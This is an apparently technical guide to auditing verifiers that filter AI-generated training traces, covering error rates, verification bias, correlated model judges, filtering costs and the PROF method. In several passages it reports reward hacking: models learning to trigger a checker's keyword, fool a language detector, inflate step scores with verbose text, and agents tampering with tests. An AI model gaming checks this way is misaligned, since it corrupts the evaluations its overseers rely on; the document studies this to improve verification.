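FPR = A·(1 − a) / (A·(1 − a) + R·(1 − r))

Suppose a verifier accepts 6,000 of 10,000 traces, and 99% of those are good. Of 200 rejected traces chosen at random, 77 (38.5%) are correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 45%.

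| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,940 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Rejected | 1,540 | 2,460 | 4,000 |
| All | 7,480 | 2,520 | 10,000 |

The verifier accepts about 79% of the good traces (5,940 of 7,480) and 2.4% of the bad ones (60 of 2,520). The interval for the rejected sample gives a true positive rate between 77% and 82%.

The FPR is less certain because it depends on only a few errors. If the 99% came from finding 3 bad traces among 300 sampled accepted traces, the true share of bad traces among all accepted traces could be between 0.3% and 2.9%, and the FPR could be between 0.8% and 6.6%.

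If a sample of 300 accepted traces contains no bad ones, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all accepted traces are bad. This is the rule of three, which gives a bound of 3/n for a clean sample of n. It works because if 1% of accepted traces were bad, a sample of 300 would be clean only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The rule limits the share of *accepted* traces that are bad, not the FPR. Suppose a strong generator produces 10,000 traces, 190 of them bad, and the verifier accepts 9,000, including 90 bad ones. Precision is 99%, but the FPR is 47% because the verifier accepted 90 of the 190 bad traces.

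Published audits can blur this distinction. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model to find counterexamples to false theorems, using a small program to check each one. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' verdicts and confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. They report a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, which is the share of accepted outputs that were bad. The FPR would also be about 2% if the programs accepted half of all outputs, but about 15% if they accepted 90%.

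The audit is still a good example for others, because it covers both kinds of verdict and uses real model outputs. Zouak and colleagues had given up on testing the programs' code directly. The programs take shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the cases that arise, so judging the code was slow and subjective.

### What an audit of accepted traces misses

A sample of accepted traces can't contain a false negative. In the example, a developer who checked only accepted traces would find a precision of 99% and never learn that the filter had thrown away a fifth of the good traces.

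A developer who checks samples of both accepted and rejected traces can still misestimate the verifier's error rates by pooling the samples without scaling each one up to the size of its group. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find disease in 5.

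Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans are typical of all 400 patients with normal scans, about 50 of the 400 have the disease, and the scan detects only 57% of cases. This corrected figure is imprecise because it is based on only five cases among those 40 patients. With three cases it would be 69%, and with seven it would be 49%. A filter audit therefore needs a reasonably large sample of rejected traces.

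The same trusted method should also be used to judge both samples. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of medical research methods, warns that using different reference tests for different patients can bias the results in either direction. The same could happen if people judged the accepted traces and a model judged the rejected ones.

### Breaking the results down

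The overall rates in the example could come from very different results on easier and harder questions. The split below adds up to the same totals.

| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Bad traces among the accepted | 9 | 51 |
| Rejected | 500 | 3,500 |
| Good traces among the rejected | 200 | 1,340 |
| TPR | 96% | 52% |
| FPR | 2.9% | 2.3% |

The verifier rejects almost half of the good traces for harder questions. A random sample of 200 rejections would include only about 25 from easier questions, too few for a useful estimate. It is better to sample a fixed number of rejections, such as 100, from each group and weight the results by group size.

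Traces should come from many questions, because a verifier's failures on attempts at the same question can be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts at one question. At that correlation, 200 traces from 25 questions provide about as much information as 42 independent traces.

The verifier's own pass rate is not a reliable measure of difficulty, because a wrong reference answer also makes a question look hard. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the average success rate of a varied group of models, which is less sensitive to any one generator's weaknesses.

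### When the trusted method is a model

People can judge only a limited number of traces, so developers often use a stronger model to audit the verifier. The auditing model's mistakes matter most when the verifier's errors are rare. Suppose the auditing model approves 95% of good traces and 10% of bad ones. If 99% of the traces the verifier accepted are good, the auditing model will approve about 94% of them, which makes the share of bad traces look about six times as large as it is.

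*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a calibration set that the model also judges, then using the model's measured error rates to correct its results. The standard correction is

true share = (share approved − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where both rates belong to the auditing model. If it approves 38.5% of the rejected traces, the corrected figure is 33.5%. The confidence interval has to allow for chance in the calibration set as well as in the audit sample.

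The correction becomes unstable when the auditing model's TPR and FPR are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises reporting both, and warns against using one calibration for several generators without justification. An auditing model related to the verifier is a poor choice even after correction, because the two may share mistakes that don't appear in a small calibration set.

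### Random and systematic errors

Two filters with the same error rates can produce very different training sets. Suppose each accepts 6,000 traces, 60 of them bad, for a precision of 99%. In one set, the bad traces are scattered across every topic. In the other, all 60 contain the same unit-conversion mistake, and the set has only 100 traces on unit conversion. A student model trained on the second set would learn unit conversion mostly from incorrect examples.

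An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the trace is good or bad. It is *systematic* if its probability also depends on something else about the question or trace, such as a topic, a format or a keyword. The best evidence that this distinction matters comes from reinforcement learning.

For random errors, a useful summary is Youden's index,

J = TPR − FPR

which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts good and bad traces equally often. It is negative if the verifier accepts bad traces more often than good ones. In the main example, J is 0.77.

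Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why J matters in reinforcement learning. The average reward is FPR for a bad attempt and FPR + J for a good one. Their training method compares each attempt with others at the same question, so the shared FPR cancels out and only J remains. Their analysis predicts that a model improves when J is positive and gets worse when J is negative, while a smaller positive J only slows learning. Their experiments on Python tasks reproduced the switch between improving and getting worse at J = 0.

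The prediction about final accuracy holds less well in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, accuracy in those experiments reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how a verifier's systematic errors affect reinforcement learning. They trained two small models on long sums with decimals and added chosen errors to an otherwise perfect verifier.

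| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower improvement |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

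The two keywords had different effects because the model learned a whole way of answering along with each word. The arithmetic in responses that began with "Certainly" was still mostly sound, while responses containing "python" had code the model couldn't run, followed by an invented result.

The starting error rates didn't predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues limited the false positives to near misses on one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers but training went worse. A checker that rejected every response in English started with a false negative rate close to 100%, but it only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector.

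Gupta and Joshi's synthesis of 58 studies, published in October 2026, similarly concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or make it collapse. But the evidence is narrow. The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from a single controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

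### What carries over to filtering

The sign of J matters for a filter too, since a positive J is the condition given earlier for self-verification to raise the share of good traces. The size of the gain is given by

precision − p = p·(1 − p)·J / acceptance rate

The size of J is a poor guide to precision, though. A verifier with a TPR of 0.52 and an FPR of 0.02 has a J of 0.5, and so does one with a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.48. On questions where 10% of traces are good, the first gives a precision of 74% and the second 18%. Filtering has no step that cancels the effect of the FPR, so the audit should report both rates.

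Systematic errors are more predictable when the generator is frozen, because it can't learn to trigger false positives. An audit of its traces therefore measures the error rates that will apply in a single round of filtering. The audit still can't show what the student will learn from the bad traces that pass the filter.

Systematic false negatives may do more damage in filtering than in reinforcement learning. A model trained with reinforcement learning can switch to a format that the checker accepts, but a frozen generator can't, so the filter removes every trace in the rejected format. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and no experiment described here compares them directly.

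The claim that a student learns more from a repeated mistake than from scattered ones is also an inference. Models that picked up cheating from a few accepted traces support it, but the cheating appeared only during later reinforcement learning.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a statistical model retrained repeatedly on its own filtered output. The model's estimates drift towards whatever the verifier treats as correct. They improve at first if the verifier is slightly biased, then level off or get worse, and they deteriorate if it is strongly biased. Language models are far more complicated, but the result is a good reason to repeat the audit after every round.

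### Looking for a pattern

For every error in an audit, the developer should record features such as the question's subject, the answer's format and the trace's length, so that error rates can be compared across those features. False negatives are usually common enough for this, but three false positives in a sample of 300 are too few to show a pattern. To find more false positives, the developer can check accepted traces that a different verifier rejects, as long as those cases are left out of the estimate of the overall rate.

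Another way to find patterns is to construct test cases whose correct verdict is certain. Xin did this with the rewritten reference answers described earlier and with others whose meaning had been changed. This produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers without human labelling. Grouping the wrong answers by size exposed the off-by-one flaw, which was not visible in the overall error rate. The same approach works for code, where one can insert a bug into a correct program and check that the tests catch it.

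### When the generator improves

A verifier's error rates can change when the model producing the answers changes, even if the verifier stays the same. In the earlier example, from a study in which Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 90% of right answers from both models, J would be 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.07 for Qwen3-32B.

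Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other visible errors. A stronger model that misses a case early tends to reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution reads well. Zhou and colleagues were filtering sampled answers, so we can apply their finding to training data without extrapolating from reinforcement learning.

A larger verifier may not solve the problem. With strong generators, GPT-4o helped only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. These are older models, so a newer verifier might do better, but the developer would have to test it on the new generator's traces.

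Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that checkers that use references drift similarly. Experiments by Huang and colleagues provide some support, since rule-based checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger generators.

### Records, fixed tests and new audits

A developer needs an exact record of both the generator and the verifier to tell which one has changed. Under Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol, developers report the verifier's identity and version, its answer extraction settings, and its coverage, which is the share of inputs that get a verdict. They also report the FPR and FNR, or J with an interval, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. The equivalent for filtering is to take these measurements in every round.

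For traces that use tools, Li and colleagues add the sandbox, time limit and package versions to the record. The developer also needs to record a model judge's exact prompt and sampling settings. Saving the rejected traces lets the developer run a corrected verifier on them later instead of generating new ones.

A *fixed test set* of known good and bad traces detects changes in the verifier. It can start with traces from the first audit, and the developer should add an example of every new failure. After each update, the developer runs the verifier on the set and investigates any verdict that changes. The set can't detect drift in the generator, because its existing traces never change, and it stops being a fair test if anyone uses it to train the verifier.

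A smaller check can run continuously between full audits. Cai and colleagues developed one for reinforcement learning, in which a second verifier rechecks a random fraction of the rejected answers. In the main example, rechecking 10% of the 4,000 rejected traces should find about 154 good ones, which scales up to 1,540 among all the rejections. The method treats all 6,000 accepted traces as good, so it estimates the false negative rate as 1,540/(1,540 + 6,000), or 20.4%, close to the true 20.6%. Because of that assumption, it can't detect false positives. Any bad traces that the second verifier accepts will also inflate the estimate.

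A new audit is due when any of these things happens:

- The generator, its prompt or its sampling settings change.
- The verifier's code, model, prompt, threshold or environment changes.
- The questions come from a new source or subject.
- The acceptance rate for a subject or difficulty level moves by more than chance would explain. At 60% of 10,000 independent traces, chance accounts for about one point either way, and for more if many traces share a question.
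- A newly trained model becomes the generator for another round.

Changing the generator requires fresh samples of both accepted and rejected traces. After a small change to the verifier, it is often enough to run the old and new versions on the same traces and judge a sample of the traces where they disagree.

### Signs of each silent failure

Most silent failures leave a sign that the developer can find by looking beyond the acceptance rate.

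| Silent failure | Sign that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Checker rejects right answers in an unusual form | Good traces in the rejected sample share a format |
| Reference answer is wrong | Most attempts agree on a different answer, and a person confirms it |
| Right answers come from luck or invalid steps | A reader finds bad reasoning in accepted traces from questions with low pass rates |
| Tests are too weak | Programs with deliberate bugs pass |
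| Tests are too strict or broken | A known correct solution fails |
| Agent tampers with the check | Protected files differ before and after the run |
| Learned verifier rewards style | Scores change when someone rewords a trace without changing its logic |
| Generator's mistakes become harder to detect | A fresh audit finds a higher FPR, even if the acceptance rate has risen |
| Model repeats its own mistake when judging | Another model or a reference contradicts a unanimous verdict |
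| Software update changes verdicts | Results on the fixed test set change |
| Pipeline counts crashes as rejections | Coverage is low for one type of answer |

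## Comparing costs and combining checks

A check that costs almost nothing to run can still be expensive if it rejects good traces, because the developer has already paid to generate them. Developers can compare verifiers more usefully by the total cost of each good trace that reaches the training set and by how many bad traces come with it. Combining two checks can remove most of those bad traces for little extra money, but only if the checks make different mistakes.

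### The cost of one good trace

If generating a trace costs g and checking it costs c, then

cost per good accepted trace = (g + c) / (p·TPR)

because only a share p·TPR of the generated traces are both good and accepted. Labels, tests and references add a fixed cost, which the developer divides by the number of good traces kept.

In this example, half of the traces in the dataset are good, meaning that they reach the right result, and g is 1, so every other cost is a multiple of the cost of generating one trace. The error rates and checking costs in the table are assumptions. The self-verification figures follow the earlier example, in which fifteen verdicts take twenty model calls, and assume that each call costs 0.3.

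| Check | TPR | FPR | Checking cost | Cost per good trace | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 50.0% |
| Answer checker | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.2 | 98.9% |
| Tests | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 86.4% |
| Learned verifier | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 2.75 | 88.9% |
| Self-verification | 0.74 | 0.10 | 6 | 18.9 | 88.1% |

No check brings the cost of a good trace below the 2.0 of the unfiltered set, so the benefit of checking is higher precision. The answer checker and the tests cost the same, but the answer checker lets through one bad trace for every 100 good ones, while the tests let through about 16.

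Filtering can still save money because it avoids training on the rejected traces. If training on one trace costs t, the unfiltered set costs 2 + 2t per good trace and the answer checker's set costs about 2.2 + t. The checker therefore saves money once t exceeds about 0.22, while self-verification does so only once t reaches about 20. This calculation assumes that bad traces are worthless, but the experiments with failing code give some reason to doubt that.

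Self-verification is expensive partly because it makes all twenty calls even when the first one rejects the trace. If the pipeline stops at the first rejection, most bad traces in this example need only two or three verdicts, and the cost per good trace falls to about 11.8. That is still more than four times the cost with the learned verifier.

Other plausible inputs give very different results. If the answer checker accepts only 47% of right answers, as one rule-based checker did in general science, its cost rises to 4.3. If the learned verifier accepts 83% of bad traces, as one did with a strong generator, its precision falls to 49%, no better than not filtering. On hard questions with p = 0.1, every cost is five times higher, and precision falls to 91% for the answer checker and to 41–47% for the other three. The developer should therefore use error rates from an audit and calculate cost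 and precision separately for easy and hard questions.

### Fixed costs and dataset size

Suppose the fixed costs are 30,000 units for the references, 60,000 for the tests, and 20,000 for the learned verifier's labels and training, while self-verification has none. (If generating a trace costs 10 cents, these are $3,000, $6,000 and $2,000.) The table shows the total cost per good trace for three dataset sizes.

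| Check | 1,000 good traces | 10,000 good traces | 100,000 good traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 32.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Tests | 62.2 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Learned verifier | 22.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Self-verification | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 |

Self-verification is cheapest for up to about 1,200 good traces, the learned verifier for about 1,200 to 19,000, and the answer checker beyond that.

These figures assume that the dataset grows by adding more attempts at the same questions. Adding new questions probably teaches the student more, but each one needs its own reference or tests. If a reference costs 6 units and the developer keeps two good traces per question, references add 3 units to the cost of each good trace, regardless of dataset size. A learned verifier avoids this cost on new questions that resemble the ones it was trained on.

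Audits also belong in the fixed cost, and a developer who changes generators often should expect to pay for several.

### Requiring two checks to pass

The simplest way to combine checks is to accept a trace only if it passes all of them. (The cascade of rules and a model judge does the opposite, accepting a trace if either check passes, which raises recall at some cost in precision.)

If the tests and the learned verifier make independent errors, together they accept 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of good traces and 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of bad ones, which raises precision to 98.1%. The learned verifier runs only on traces that pass the tests, which keeps the cost per good trace at about 2.9.

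The result is much worse if both checks accept the same bad traces. When every bad trace that the learned verifier accepts also passes the tests, the combination accepts 10% of bad traces and precision is 88.4%. This is slightly lower than the learned verifier's precision alone, because the tests remove some good traces and no bad ones.

Most real pairs of checks fall somewhere between these cases. If φ is the correlation between the two checks' verdicts on bad traces, the share of bad traces that pass both is

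FPR₁·FPR₂ + φ·√(FPR₁(1 − FPR₁)·FPR₂(1 − FPR₂))

| Correlation φ | Bad traces that pass both | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 98.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 95.4% |
| 0.4 | 5.8% | 92.9% |
| 0.79 (the maximum here) | 10.0% | 88.4% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the number of bad traces in the training set. To estimate φ, the developer needs to run both checks on a sample of traces known to be bad.

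As with adding more tests, each extra check also removes more good traces, especially on hard questions.

### How often model judges share mistakes

Using several model judges seems like an easy way to get independent checks, but the judges tend to be wrong about the same items. The earlier estimate that nine judges are worth about two votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. He had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

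n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where φ is now the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391 in this experiment, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, hundreds of times the rate of about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split ones, where the majority was right on only 63.1% of items. Requiring unanimity would therefore improve the filter's precision, but it would discard two thirds of the data.

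The panel was also no better than its best judge. It got 72.0% of the items right, compared with 71.8% for the best judge, and on two similar datasets the best judge was ahead by 2.5 and 6.5 points. A developer needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best, but labelling a few hundred may be a better use of money than running eight more judges.

People often disagree about items like these, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli found 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right choice is clearer. Neither task involves checking a long reasoning trace, so the correlation could be higher or lower for trace filtering.

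Choosing judges from different companies doesn't prevent correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on 400 RewardBench items. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges worth 1.4 independent votes.

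Mixing strong and weak judges did more to make their errors independent. Errors by frontier models and by small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker judges make more mistakes, and on RewardBench the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

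Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule. They trained a program to choose between plain majority voting and rules that allow for shared errors, using 100 labelled examples per dataset. The program chose plain majority voting on each of eight factuality datasets, so a developer can reasonably start with that rule.

### Combining tests with a learned verifier

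Checks that work in different ways are more likely to make different mistakes. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing the best of 26 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One used tests, some of them written by a model, and the other used a learned verifier that read the agent's whole trace. The tests chose a correct attempt for 43.7% of the tasks and the learned verifier for 42.8%. Combining them raised this to 51.0%. At least one attempt was correct on 64.4% of the tasks, so the combination closed about a third of the gap between the tests alone and a perfect choice.

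On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the model-written tests distinguished the top-ranked correct attempts from the top-ranked incorrect ones, so many attempts tied. The learned verifier could break ties, but Jain and colleagues found that it paid close attention to what the agent had written about its own work. For example, it accepted one failed attempt while focusing on the agent's claims to have fixed the bug and handled edge cases. When the verifier saw only the final code change, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They take this drop as a sign that it relied on such claims, but removing the rest of the trace also removed the output of commands the agent ran, which is legitimate evidence.

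*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also reports that generated tests combined with a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the work, can work better than either alone. Both results come from choosing among attempts at test time, not from filtering training data. For filtering, the verifier's accuracy on single traces matters too. *SWE-RM* (2025) finds that the quality of a learned verifier for code also depends on this accuracy and on whether its scores match the true chance of success.

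### PROF

Answer checkers and process verifiers should also complement each other, because an answer checker ignores the steps and a process verifier doesn't use the reference answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROF (Process Consistency Filter), which combines the two during reinforcement learning on maths problems.

1. The model in training attempts each problem several times, and an answer checker separates the right attempts from the wrong ones.
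2. A process verifier scores every step, and PROF averages the scores for each attempt. It penalises attempts that have only one step or too many.
3. PROF keeps a fixed number of attempts, as close as possible to half right and half wrong. It keeps the right attempts with the highest step scores.
4. It chooses the wrong attempts at random in one version. In another, it uses the step scores to remove wrong attempts whose reasoning looks sound.
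5. The model then learns from the attempts that remain, with a reward based only on their answers.

Suppose there are 16 attempts and PROF keeps 8. If 10 are right, it keeps the 4 right attempts with the best steps. If only 3 are right, it keeps all 3, however bad their steps are. So on the hardest problems, PROF doesn't remove any right answers reached through bad steps, though that is where they matter most. A developer who adapted the method for supervised fine-tuning would not need the wrong attempts and could instead require a minimum step score.

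The process verifier sorts traces only moderately well. Ye and colleagues took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, and Claude judged that 26.3% of the correct responses contained flawed reasoning. Removing the half of the correct responses that the process verifier scored lowest removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. By Claude's judgments, 18% of the remaining responses were flawed, and the filter also discarded 44% of the sound responses.

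Even so, PROF improved results in most of the main experiments. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Reward from answers only | Step scores added to the reward | PROF, wrong attempts chosen at random | PROF, wrong attempts chosen by step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
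| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding the process verifier's scores to the reward hurt performance, because the model learned to raise them with verbose, repetitive steps. The verifier worked better as a filter, although one version of PROF scored below the ordinary method on Llama. The gains on the 7-billion-parameter model are small, and each method has only one reported score, with no spread across training seeds. A much smaller process verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave nearly the same results on that model (51.0 and 50.5).

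Another experiment is closer to rejection sampling because its training method, RAFT++, uses only attempts with right answers. Training on all the right answers among eight attempts gave an average score of 37.8. Using PROF to keep at most four attempts gave 39.3, with less training data. The model still generated new attempts as it trained, so a single round of filtering might not produce the same gain.

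The evidence that PROF improves the reasoning itself is weaker. Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct test responses from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained on answers alone. Both figures are below the 26.3% found before training, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for most of the improvement, though the two audits used different samples.

### Choosing checks in four situations

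The table gives a starting point for four common situations. These choices apply unless a small trial has already shown that random selection works as well.

| Situation | First check | Second check | What to audit | When to skip filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with known answers | Rules that compare the answer with the reference | A process verifier that ranks the accepted traces for each question | Right answers the rules reject, and the steps in accepted traces on hard questions | The generator already solves most questions |
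| Code in repositories with tests | The tests, run from a clean copy | A learned verifier that reads the code change and the trace | Whether known correct fixes pass, and whether accepted changes really work | Failed attempts contain useful recoveries, or too few tasks would remain |
| Science with free-form answers | Rules, then a model judge that sees the reference | The probability the generator gives to the reference answer | Wrong answers the judge accepts, by subject and difficulty | The judge barely separates right answers from wrong ones |
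| Open-ended work with no reference | A model judge with a detailed rubric | A judge whose errors differ from the first one's | The rubric as well as the judge's verdicts | The judge does not agree with experts in a pilot |

In maths, the rules already give high precision if a trace counts as good whenever its answer is right, so the second check is worth running only when the steps matter. It is most useful on questions with a low pass rate. Ranking traces within each question preserves the mix of questions. None of the OpenThoughts filters for maths beat random selection, so even the first check needs testing when the teacher is strong.

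For code, the developer should run the tests first because they take less compute than a model that reads the whole trace. The developer should also track how many tasks the filter removes. Jain and colleagues generated agent traces for 4,578 tasks and kept 3,321 successful traces. These covered 2,048 tasks, so more than half of the tasks dropped out of the training data. Sampling more attempts at the missing tasks may recover some of them. If that takes too much compute, the developer can keep failed traces that contain useful debugging, as long as the agent didn't tamper with the tests. Broken tests are a reason to repair or drop a task, but they aren't evidence about whether filtering is worthwhile elsewhere.

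In science, rules alone reject too many right answers. If the rules accept 47% of them and a judge costing 0.1 per call recovers half of the rest, the cost per good trace in the earlier example falls from 4.3 to about 2.9. The judge will also accept some wrong answers, so a second check should work differently from the judge.

One candidate for the second check, taken from reinforcement learning, is the probability a model assigns to the reference answer when that answer follows the model's own reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that this score ranked a right response above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model judge. The score is too low when a correct answer is worded differently from the reference, so it may suit ranking better than a strict threshold. It also depends on the generator's own probabilities and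 on the accuracy of the reference, so the audit should include questions where the score and the judge give different results.

In open-ended work, both the judge and the rubric can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge that wrongly accepted 10.3% of rubric items in medicine and 19.8% in science, measured against a panel of frontier models. On difficult rubric items, 18 judges scored between 56% and 85% when their accuracy on met criteria was averaged with their accuracy on unmet criteria. Guessing would score 50%.

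A better judge can't fix a rubric with the wrong criteria. In one reinforcement learning experiment, a model trained with a strong judge met more of the rubric's criteria, but judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. Experts should read some accepted and rejected traces without seeing the rubric and say which they would want a student to learn from. Li and colleagues recommend publishing the rubric and judge details with the data, because an apparent improvement may reflect only one judge's preferences.

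If the judge's verdicts are close to chance in the pilot, adding more judges like it is unlikely to help. The developer can remove duplicates, truncated responses and other obvious defects, keep the rest, and spend the money on better questions or a better generator.
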